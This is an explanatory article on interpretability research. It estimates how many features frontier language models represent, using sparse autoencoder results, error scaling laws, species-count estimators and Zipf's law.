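# How many features frontier language models hold, and what a complete dictionary of them would cost

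## What is a feature, and how many have researchers said a model holds?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its predictions are good, and nobody decides what any one of those numbers is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. Since about 2022, much of their work has been based on the idea that a model's internal state at any point in a text is a sum of *features*, each representing some property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. If the idea holds, a complete list of a model's features would be something like a dictionary of its concepts. OpenAI and Anthropic have published partial dictionaries with tens of millions of entries, and people at both companies have suggested that complete ones might have a billion entries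 or far more.

### Concepts as directions

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token is represented by a list of d numbers called its activation vector, where d is the width of the layer. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, d is 768. The vectors of most interest here come from the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. The term "subject model" refers to the model under study, as distinct from the smaller networks that researchers train to study it.

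One can picture an activation vector as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in that space. An early hint came from word vectors, where the arrow for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the hypothesis an exact form. A feature is a function that assigns a number zᵢ to a text: how positive its sentiment is, whether it is a question, whether it is about dogs. Each feature has a fixed direction aᵢ, and the activation vector x is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its number:

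x = Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ, with i running from 1 to M.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds two conditions to the same equation: no zᵢ is negative, and only a few are nonzero on any one input. The number of features, M, is unknown.

A feature is harder to define than the equation suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper that set off much of this research, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions without committing to any. They wrote with one of them in mind, roughly that a feature is a property that a large enough network would give a dedicated neuron. For Garg and colleagues, a feature is a property of the text alone and can exist without any model. Text has endless properties of this kind, so a count only makes sense for those that a particular subject model represents as directions, and M is the number of these.

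A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If M is larger than d, some directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition, and it has a price. Suppose a later layer reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a probe direction bᵢ, scaled so that feature i alone would give exactly zᵢ. With other features present, the reading becomes

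zᵢ + Σⱼ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over every j other than i.

The second term is interference: the error that other active features contribute because their directions are not perpendicular to the probe.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes an example small enough to check by hand. Three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The same directions serve as probes, and any negative reading becomes zero, as with the common activation function ReLU. The survey covers the cases where one feature is active and where all three are, and the same arithmetic works when two are active.

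| Active features | Activation vector | Raw readings of A, B, C | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0: exact |
| A and B at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0: right features, half strength |
| A at 2, B at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0: B disappears |
| A, B and C at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0: same as no feature at all |

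So the plane holds three features without error as long as no two are active at once. If each is active on one token in a thousand, independently of the others, then exactly one is active on about three tokens in a thousand, and two or more on about three in a million. At that rate, the network gains a third feature and almost never makes an error because of it. Wider layers gain far more features relative to the error they add, because a high-dimensional space has a great many directions that are nearly perpendicular.

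Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions (superposition). They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, on overlapping directions. The researchers warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Nobody can look up the true features of a language model, so the evidence for superposition there is indirect. Methods that assume superposition find large numbers of directions that make sense to people.

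### Sparse autoencoders, and three numbers to keep apart

The main such method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from a large sample of activation vectors. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that OpenAI applied to GPT-4. The researchers first choose a dictionary size n, much larger than d. The autoencoder then processes each activation vector x in four steps.

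1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from x and multiplies the result by a matrix W with n rows. This yields n scores, one for each entry of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues call the entries latents.
2. A rule named TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero: z = TopK(W(x − b)). The number k is the active count.
3. The decoder multiplies the surviving scores by a second matrix V and adds the offset back: x̂ = Vz + b. Each of V's n columns is a direction in the subject model's activation space, so x̂ is a weighted sum of k directions from the dictionary.
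4. Training compares x̂ with x. The loss is the squared distance between them, ‖x − x̂‖², and small changes to W, V and b reduce it over a very large number of examples. Whatever distance remains at the end is the reconstruction error.

In the plane with three directions, a perfectly trained autoencoder with n = 3 and k = 1 would rebuild every vector that comes from a single active feature but fail on most mixtures of features.

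In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. They did not fix k. Their encoder set negative scores to zero, and their loss included a penalty that grows with the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The number of active latents therefore varied from token to token, and averaged below 300 in each of their three dictionaries. Both this method and the fixed-k version train only for accurate reconstruction from few latents, and neither loss refers to concepts. Researchers check afterwards whether a latent stands for anything recognisable, mostly by reading the passages on which it is active.

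Nobody has measured M, the number of features in the subject model. Reports on this work often confuse it with n, the dictionary size, which researchers choose. The largest Claude dictionary has 33,554,432 entries because that number is a power of two (2²⁵) and fitted the team's budget, not because of any measurement of Claude. Gao and colleagues gave an extreme example of how loosely n is tied to M. An infinitely large dictionary with only one latent active at a time could reconstruct every vector perfectly by filling the whole space with latents, but it would reveal no structure.

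The remaining number is the count of latents that still activate after training. Many stop activating during training and never recover. Both teams call a latent dead if it doesn't activate over a sample of 10 million tokens, and alive otherwise. Roughly 65% of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary were dead, which leaves about 12 million alive, while Gao and colleagues kept the dead share of their 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary down to 7%. The test can misclassify latents for rare concepts. A working latent that activates, on average, once in 10 million tokens has a better than one-in-three chance of not activating in the sample and being counted as dead.

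The alive count can also be lower or higher than M, so it isn't an estimate of M either. It is too low if the dictionary has no entry for some features the model represents, and too high if some latents respond to no coherent property or if several latents divide one feature among them. The latter can happen when a larger dictionary replaces a single latent with several more specific ones (feature splitting). Gao and colleagues judged that many of their latents, especially those for GPT-4, did not yet respond cleanly enough to one thing. Templeton and colleagues call every dictionary entry a "feature", including dead ones, so the "34 million features" in their paper is a value of n.

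### The published figures

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues wrote, "We don't have an estimate of how many features there are," and they were unsure whether finding all of them was the right way to frame the goal. They did not believe they had come close to the full set, even for the single middle layer they had studied, and thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short", which implies a factor of at least a hundred. They also said that finding a full set for all layers would take more computation than training the model did. The version of the paper that appeared as a preprint in May 2026 has the same wording.

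The largest figure came a few weeks later, on 6 June 2024. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the work of Gao and colleagues, lists among the method's limitations that to map the concepts in frontier models fully, "we may need to scale to billions or trillions of features". This refers to frontier models in general and gives no total for GPT-4 or for a particular layer. The figure is also for n, the size of the dictionary that researchers might have to train. If as large a share of latents died as in the largest Claude dictionary, n would have to be about three times the number of useful entries. Because "billions or trillions" covers a range of a thousandfold or more, it is more useful as a claim that tens of millions are far too few than as an estimate. In the technical paper, Gao and colleagues gave no number, but they expected that, given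 the broad abilities of models like GPT-4, a faithful account of the model's state would need large numbers of sparse features.

In July 2024 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closest to explaining how he reached an estimate. His note "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), starts from a dictionary that had resolved 13 million features, evidently the alive latents of the largest Claude dictionary. That dictionary had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street corners, and each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred of these. Olah concluded that there were "at least two orders of magnitude more features", and probably more. A hundred times 13 million is 1.3 billion. Olah did not do this multiplication, which applies a ratio guessed for places in one city to everything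 the model has learned. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like thoughts that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known figure in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay for general readers, he wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but believed there might be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". The 30 million is again the dictionary size, including dead latents; counting only live ones would have widened the gap between his two figures. He did not define "small" or specify a layer, and presumably meant the whole model. His billion is close to the product that Olah's argument implies and may well come from it, but Amodei cited no source.

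The difference between one layer and a whole model matters more than these statements suggest. A feature that enters the residual stream early can persist through dozens of later layers, so the total for a model depends on whether researchers count it once or once per layer. If the same billion concepts were present at each of 50 layers, separate dictionaries for each layer would need 50 billion entries in total. Templeton and colleagues also suspected that many features are spread across several layers, so that no single layer contains them cleanly. Some of the difference between Amodei's figure and OpenAI's could come from how features are counted across layers, although neither text gives enough detail to tell.

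No later headline figure seems to have replaced Amodei's. The theoretical work of 2026 is about how many features a layer could hold, rather than how many a given model does hold. Even in that work, the meaning of "capacity" is unsettled, and Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that come up in discussions of it.

OpenAI, Templeton and colleagues, and Amodei made the three statements that people usually quote, and none of them gave a derivation. Two of the statements appear in lists of limitations, and the third is a single sentence in a policy essay. They are the impressions of people who have worked closely with these dictionaries or who run the companies that build them, so they are worth taking seriously as hunches. But an outsider cannot use them to check whether the right number is a hundred million or a trillion.

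Three lines of reasoning could provide such a check. The first is extrapolation, in which researchers train dictionaries of increasing size, record how the reconstruction error falls and which new concepts appear, and project the trend to the point where little is left to find. The second uses the statistics of rare concepts in the text, as Olah's coffee shop example does informally. If researchers know how often concepts of different kinds occur, and how rare a concept can be before a model fails to learn it, they can estimate how many the model could have learned. The third is a capacity argument, based on how many overlapping directions fit into a layer's d dimensions before interference makes them unreadable. It can set an upper limit on M, but a model may not use all of that capacity.

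## What do larger dictionaries find, and where does the trend lead?

Extrapolation requires several dictionaries that differ mainly in size. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using the same sparsity penalty for each. All three accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, but they differed greatly in how many latents still activated after training.

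| Dictionary size (n) | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, n grows 32-fold and the number of live latents grows about 11-fold.

### What the extra latents are

Some of the additional latents subdivide what a smaller dictionary already covered. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. Other latents are new. Near their San Francisco latents, the two larger dictionaries have a group for earthquakes, but Templeton and colleagues found nothing related to it in that region of the smallest dictionary. The earthquake latents clearly add to the list of known features. It is less clear whether the extra San Francisco latents do,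 because the eleven could be separate features or one feature split into eleven pieces.

If larger dictionaries mostly split old latents, the contents of small dictionaries should disappear as n grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* tests this with dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries, trained on two embedding models, which are language models that turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in all five larger sizes. The larger dictionaries also had about as many broad latents as the small ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones.

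The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary recovers the n most common features, where n grows with the size of the dictionary. But if the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the proof only guarantees that a dictionary of a million entries will recover something on the order of the thousand most common ones, although simulations recover many more. If the same result holds for the inner layers of a model like Claude, enlarging a dictionary adds new features and keeps those already found, so it makes sense to ask how many there are in total. The paper gives no estimate of this total, M, except that it is likely very large.

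There is also some evidence that larger dictionaries better capture the features that researchers expect in advance. Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text, and looked for the single latent that did best on each. On GPT-2 small, dictionaries with more latents generally scored better. As they point out, the test depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

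Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, or roughly 19 or 20 of the 32, in their largest Claude dictionary, although Claude could list every borough when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. To test for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt that mentioned it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it, and a human rater judged whether the concept was the most important part of any explanation.

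Dividing 12 million by 0.6, which gives 20 million, is not a reliable way to estimate how many features the layer has. Boroughs are fairly well-known places, and the dictionaries tend to omit the concepts that are rarest in text, so coverage of obscure subjects must be far lower. The test can also understate coverage. A latent that was only the sixth most active would have counted as missing, and the reconstruction may include the model's information about a borough without a latent specific to that borough. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for New York State could pick out together.

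### Do dead latents mean that the features are running out?

Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the high share of dead features in the largest Claude dictionary. That share could also mean that the layer had few features left to find and that the real number is close to 12 million, but they did not draw this conclusion.

In their work on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died if they took no countermeasures. A latent that never activates has no effect on the reconstruction, so training can't improve it and it tends to stay dead. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responded to the same direction that it contributed to the reconstruction. They also added a loss term that trained the highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active latents had missed.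 With these changes, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-entry dictionary were dead. That left about 15 million live latents, more than in the Claude dictionary, which had twice as many entries.

GPT-4 is a different model, and its dictionary came from a layer five sixths of the way through the network instead of halfway, so the two live counts are not a fair comparison of the models. But in Gao and colleagues' own results, the dead share varies from 90% to 7% with the training method, so it can't measure how many features remain to be found. A low dead share is also ambiguous, because the extra loss term trains dead latents to reduce the error, and a direction can do that whether or not the subject model uses it.

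### The scaling law for reconstruction error

The more systematic approach is to ignore individual latents and plot how the reconstruction error falls as n grows. Templeton and colleagues found that their training loss fell roughly as a power law in the amount of computation, but left units off some plots for commercial reasons. Gao and colleagues published a formula with its constants. Their error is a normalised one: 1 is the error from guessing the average activation vector every time, and 0 is a perfect reconstruction. For dictionaries trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, they fitted

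L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ log k + βₙ log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k),

with α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The logarithms are natural. The first term depends on the dictionary size and is the reducible part of the error. The second depends only on the active count k, so no enlargement of the dictionary can remove it.

For a fixed k the formula becomes much simpler. Take k = 32, whose logarithm is about 3.47.

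1. The parts of the first exponent without n add up to −0.50 + 0.26 × 3.47 = 0.40, and exp(0.40) is about 1.49.
2. The parts with n add up to (−0.017 − 0.042 × 3.47) log n, or −0.163 log n. Taking the exponential turns this into n to the power −0.163.
3. The second term is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47), which is about 0.20.

With 32 active latents (k = 32), L = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20. The table gives the values of this formula for several sizes, along with those for k = 128.

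| Dictionary size (n) | Reducible error, k = 32 | Total error, k = 32 | Reducible error, k = 128 | Total error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.054 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.017 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.18 |

At k = 32, a tenfold larger dictionary removes about 31% of the remaining reducible error, and halving that error takes a dictionary about 70 times larger. Because the reducible error follows a power law, these ratios hold at every dictionary size and the improvement never stops, so there is no plateau from which to read off M. The total error does level off near 0.20, but that floor is not a measure of the number of features. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may come from noise or other structure in the activation vectors that a sparse dictionary cannot capture.

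One might hope that a finite M would at least bend the curve early. A simple model shows why it might not. Suppose that each feature missing from the dictionary adds error in proportion to how often it occurs, and that frequency falls as a power of rank. A dictionary with the n most common of M features then leaves an error proportional to n^(−a) − M^(−a), where a is a constant that depends on how steeply frequency falls. The second part is the same for every n, so a curve fit cannot separate it from the irreducible error. With the constants for k = 32, the fitted curve is equally compatible with

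- an unlimited supply of features and an irreducible error of 0.20,
- a trillion features and an irreducible error of 0.22, or
- a billion features and an irreducible error of 0.25.

Distinguishing the three cases would require training a dictionary with more than a billion entries and checking whether the error had stopped falling.

The extrapolation itself may also be unreliable. The plot of the joint law covers dictionaries of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries, so a billion is about ten thousand times beyond the data. The irreducible error is uncertain too. Gao and colleagues separately fitted error against training computation, using dictionaries trained to reach the lowest error for a fixed amount of computation. That fit gives an irreducible error of 0.09, roughly half of what the joint law gives at the values of k in their plots.

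A falling error also doesn't prove that a dictionary has found more features. Gao and colleagues caution that it is unfair to compare errors across dictionary sizes, because a larger dictionary can pass more information about each vector. Naming 32 entries takes about 32 more bits each time the dictionary doubles in size. Some of the improvement in the table would probably occur even if the new entries corresponded to nothing in GPT-4.

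Nothing in the published curves indicates that the largest dictionaries are nearly complete. If the scaling law continues to hold, a dictionary of a billion entries would still have half the reducible error of one with 16 million.

### Have researchers trained anything larger since?

Training larger dictionaries would test the extrapolation, but recent public releases have mostly covered more layers and more models instead. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but the "millions" are apparently a total across many dictionaries. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries at three places in every layer. One set of the larger dictionaries, across 28 layers, contains about 5.5 million entries, many of which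 may represent the same concept at different depths.

Other recent collections are similar in size. *Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026), a study of how models settle on an output language, uses public dictionaries for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, which it says contain between ten thousand and a hundred thousand features. These are hundreds of times smaller than the 2024 dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4, so they cannot show whether the error curve bends at tens of millions of entries or beyond.

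Results from the new collections give some reason to doubt that a larger dictionary is always better. In He and colleagues' tests on the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, the 65,000-entry dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably than the 16,000-entry ones at the same level of sparsity. The researchers suspect that the larger dictionaries split stable features into less consistent pieces.

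### How much of GPT-4 does the dictionary capture?

Reconstruction error measures how far reconstructed activation vectors are from the originals, but even a small error in the wrong direction could greatly affect the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the layer's activation vectors in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-entry dictionary. This made the model's predictions as poor as those of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

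This result sounds much worse than the figure such papers usually give, although both come from the same experiment. The usual method compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the layer's whole output to zero. By that standard, the dictionary recovers 98.2% of the performance. Gao and colleagues consider this misleading, because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The compute comparison is more informative. Developers spend heavily for small reductions in loss, so a dictionary that undoes a tenfold increase in training compute has left out something important.

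The 10% figure does not measure the share of GPT-4's features that the dictionary found. Loss falls slowly as training computation rises, so a model trained with a tenth of the computation has much more than a tenth of the ability. The shortfall also includes irreducible error, which more entries would not reduce. If many of the missing features are rare, their absence would hardly affect the average loss, so a dictionary could do well on this test while missing most of the features.

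### Larger models need larger dictionaries

These numbers do not apply directly to other models. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with k = 32 on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up but varied in pretraining compute by a factor of about a million. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew. A forecast based on GPT-4 would therefore be too optimistic for a larger model of the same kind.

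We would expect this result if larger models represent more features in total, but it could also occur if they represent more features on each token. The experiment held the active count at 32. If a larger model represents more features on each token, 32 latents will miss a larger part of every activation vector, even if the total number of features has not grown.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) counts features more directly, with a similar limitation. It used one method to find 433 interpretable features in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 14,022 in a Llama model with 8 billion, a 32-fold increase for a model 16 times as large. However, the researchers adjusted the settings to each model and raised the number of active features in line with the layer's width. Both totals are far smaller than the dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4, so they are better evidence of how one method's yield grows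 than of how many features either model has.

### Counting unseen features like unseen species

Ecologists have well-developed methods for a similar problem. A forest survey never catches every species, but ecologists can use the number of species caught only once or twice to help estimate how many they missed. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces such methods from counts of alpine plants and butterflies to an estimate of how many words Shakespeare knew.

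The simplest estimator is the Good–Turing rule, under which the chance that the next specimen belongs to an unseen species is about equal to the share of specimens whose species has appeared exactly once. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) explains that the rule requires no assumption about how common each species is. Anne Chao's estimator gives the number of unseen species as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species that appeared once and f₂ the number that appeared twice. This figure is best understood as a minimum.

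Suppose a collector catches 1,000 butterflies of 100 species, with 20 species caught once and 10 caught twice. The next butterfly has a 20/1,000 = 2% chance of belonging to a new species, and about 20²/(2 × 10) = 20 species remain unseen, for a total of about 120.

A third method, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new species a further sample will contain. If the new sample is t times the size of the old one, the prediction is f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the estimator works well up to t = 1 but can become unstable after that, because the powers of t grow quickly and magnify small errors in the counts. It is therefore suitable for predicting the result of doubling the sample, but not of increasing it a hundredfold.

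No one seems to have published an estimate of this kind for the features of a language model. The closest equivalent is in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, for which Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order for all nine and varied only the random starting values. They counted latents in two dictionaries as the same if the best overall matching between the dictionaries paired them and their directions were close in both the encoder and the decoder.

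The first two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents, so about 58% of the second was new. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight, so about 35% of the ninth was still new. That share presumably fell steadily in between, which means the nine dictionaries together contain 130,000 to 180,000 distinct latents, four to five times as many as any one of them. The Good–Turing rule predicts that a tenth dictionary would again be about 35% new.

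Paulo and Belrose also found that the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, which, taken literally, means that every further dictionary would add thousands of new latents. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and two dictionaries of 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Many of the unmatched latents had clear interpretations. Paulo and Belrose take this as evidence against a universal list of features and prefer to think of a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activation space.

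There is good evidence that counting latents involves something like counting the same feature twice under different names. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on a layer of GPT-2, again with different random starts. They matched latents by a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose, comparing only the decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About half reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced this unstable group only to about 8%.

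The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered the same regions of activation space in dictionary after dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example to show how this can happen. They placed 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 in general directions and 20 crowded into a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time. They also covered the plane, but divided it differently on each run, so the features there reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In a species count, those 20 features would have looked like a steady supply of new discoveries.

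The same bias is known to occur in other uses of these estimators. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the Good–Turing rule to units of text and warns that counting paraphrases as separate units inflates the number seen only once, which makes the estimate of what remains unseen too high. It is not known how much of Paulo and Belrose's 35% comes from this bias. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism explains every unstable latent in a real model, and the two studies examined different models and used different matching rules.

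The species estimate is still not an upper limit on M. All nine of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had 32,768 entries and the same training data, so the sample includes only latents that a dictionary of that size might learn. Features too rare for any dictionary of that size never enter the sample, however many times researchers repeat the training.

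## What does the rarity of concepts imply about the number?

To estimate how many features are too rare for existing dictionaries, we need to know how rare a concept can be before a dictionary misses it and how many rare concepts a model has learned. Templeton and colleagues measured the rarity at which their Claude dictionaries start to miss concepts, but we have to estimate the number of rare concepts from assumptions about the statistics of text.

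### A threshold that depends on dictionary size

The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Every concept had a one-word name with few other common meanings, and the names ranged from very common to very rare. They measured each name's frequency by searching text similar to the dictionaries' training data for the name with a space on either side. This produces some false matches, such as uses of "lead" that don't refer to the element.

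As in their test of London boroughs, they judged whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept from explanations of the five most active latents. A latent could count even if it also responded to other things. For the physicist Richard Feynman, the explanation "mid-20th century physicists" would not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all did not. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. For each dictionary, the team found the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent. This frequency was roughly the same in all four categories and always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, had an even chance of including a concept that appeared a little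 less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

Templeton and colleagues drew a rule of thumb from this that one should expect to need about a billion live latents to find one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That extrapolates the trend about 80-fold beyond their largest dictionary. The rule also gives only the dictionary size needed to reach a given rarity, not how rare the model's rarest features are.

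### Zipf's law

In a long text, the second most common word tends to appear about half as often as the most common one, the third most common about a third as often, and so on. This pattern, called Zipf's law, makes a word's frequency proportional to one over its rank. In a more general version, frequency is proportional to one over rank to the power s, and s = 1 gives the original law.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may explain their threshold. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) contains an argument that shows how it could. If every feature is either on or off, the best use of n latents is to give one to each of the n most common features. Under Zipf's law, if the most common feature is active on nearly every token, the nth most common is active on about one token in n, which is close to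 the observed threshold.

The same law links the number of features to the number active on a token. Suppose a layer has a billion features and 20 are active on an average token.

1. The feature of rank r is active on a share C/r of tokens, where C is a constant.
2. Adding up these shares for all M features gives the average number active at once, so C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) = 20.
3. For M = 1 billion, the sum in brackets is about ln M + 0.58, or 21.3, so C is 0.94.
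4. The commonest feature is therefore active on about 94% of tokens, and the rarest on about one token in a billion.

The calculation assumed a billion features, so it is not evidence for that number. It only shows that, under Zipf's law, a model could have a billion features with 20 active on a typical token. The rare features would contribute little to this activity, since the 12 million most common would account for 79% of it. A dictionary of exactly those 12 million would miss about four of the 20 active features on a typical token, even though it lacked almost 99% of the full list.

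The estimated number of features depends heavily on the exponent s. If the most common feature is active on every token, then 10 to the power 9/s features are active on more than one token in a billion.

| Exponent s | Features more frequent than one in a billion | Average number active per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 billion | 91 |
| 1.0 | 1 billion | 21 |
| 1.2 | about 30 million | 5 |

The threshold experiment weakly supports an exponent near 1. From the smallest Claude dictionary to the largest, the threshold fell about 11-fold, roughly in line with the growth in live latents. An exponent of 0.9 would give a 9-fold fall, and 1.2 an 18-fold fall. The curves match only approximately, so the exponent could still be 0.9, which would mean ten times as many features.

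Direct measurements point to lower exponents. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in two public dictionaries for Google's Gemma models by how often they activate. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope corresponded to an exponent of 0.74 in a dictionary with 16,000 latents and 0.57 in one with 32,000. If features followed these slopes and 100 were active on an average token, the number of features above the one-in-a-billion cut-off would be about 26 billion with the first exponent and 43 billion with the second. But latents may not be a good guide to features. If a dictionary splits one common feature among several latents, each of them activates less often, which flattens the curve. Michaud and colleagues also mention latents that stand for combinations of features, and general latents that stay inactive where a more specific one activates instead.

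They also describe a highly speculative approach that gives the opposite answer. A language model's loss falls as a power of its size. If this happens because larger models learn rarer features, the published scaling laws imply exponents between 1.07 and 1.34. The upper value would leave only about 5 million features above the cut-off, fewer than the 12 million live latents in Claude's largest dictionary, so it could be right only if most of those latents were fragments or combinations of features.

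Whatever the exponent, a layer with k active features on the average token can have at most k billion features that are each active on at least one token in a billion. This is because every billion such features add at least one active feature to the average token. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token. If the true active count is similar, the limit is about 300 billion, and in a layer with a trillion features, many would have to be active less than once in a billion tokens.

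### How often must a model see a concept?

A model has to encounter a concept a certain number of times to learn it, and its training data is finite. Suppose the subject model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, a round number for illustration, and that learning a concept takes 1,000 exposures. The rarest concept it could learn would then appear once in 20 billion tokens. With an exponent of 1, that implies about 20 billion features.

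The figure of 1,000 exposures comes from experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) on models trained on biographies of invented people. The models reached their full capacity for storing facts when they had seen each fact about 1,000 times, and stored about half as much with 100 exposures. When irrelevant text made up seven eighths of the training tokens, the amount stored fell by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times.

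Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found a similar curve in more natural conditions. They mixed short passages about 2,048 invented facts, such as a spice called Arqous that comes from celery stalks, into ordinary web text and trained models with 360 million parameters. Scores on four-choice questions rose from 34% with no exposure to 96%. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 exposures, and the curve levelled off at around 1,000. In an English–Arabic model of that size, seeing a fact in one language helped recall in the other only about 1% as much as seeing it in that second language. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it helped about 6% as much.

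Both experiments test whether a model can recall a fact, but a feature is a direction. Merullo, Smith and colleagues came closer to testing for directions in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). For each of about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, they fitted a linear map from the model's internal vector for the subject to its vector for the answer. They then used the map to edit the subject's vector and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the edits worked at least 90% of the time once a relation's subjects and answers had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, which has 1 billion.

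These thresholds held both early and late in OLMo's training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. This matters for the estimate because a fact with 1,000 exposures appeared about once every 7 million tokens in Gaber and colleagues' training data, but would appear only once every 20 billion in a 20-trillion-token run, giving the model far longer to forget it. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that the total number of exposures matters more than how close together they are, at least over this 50-fold range.

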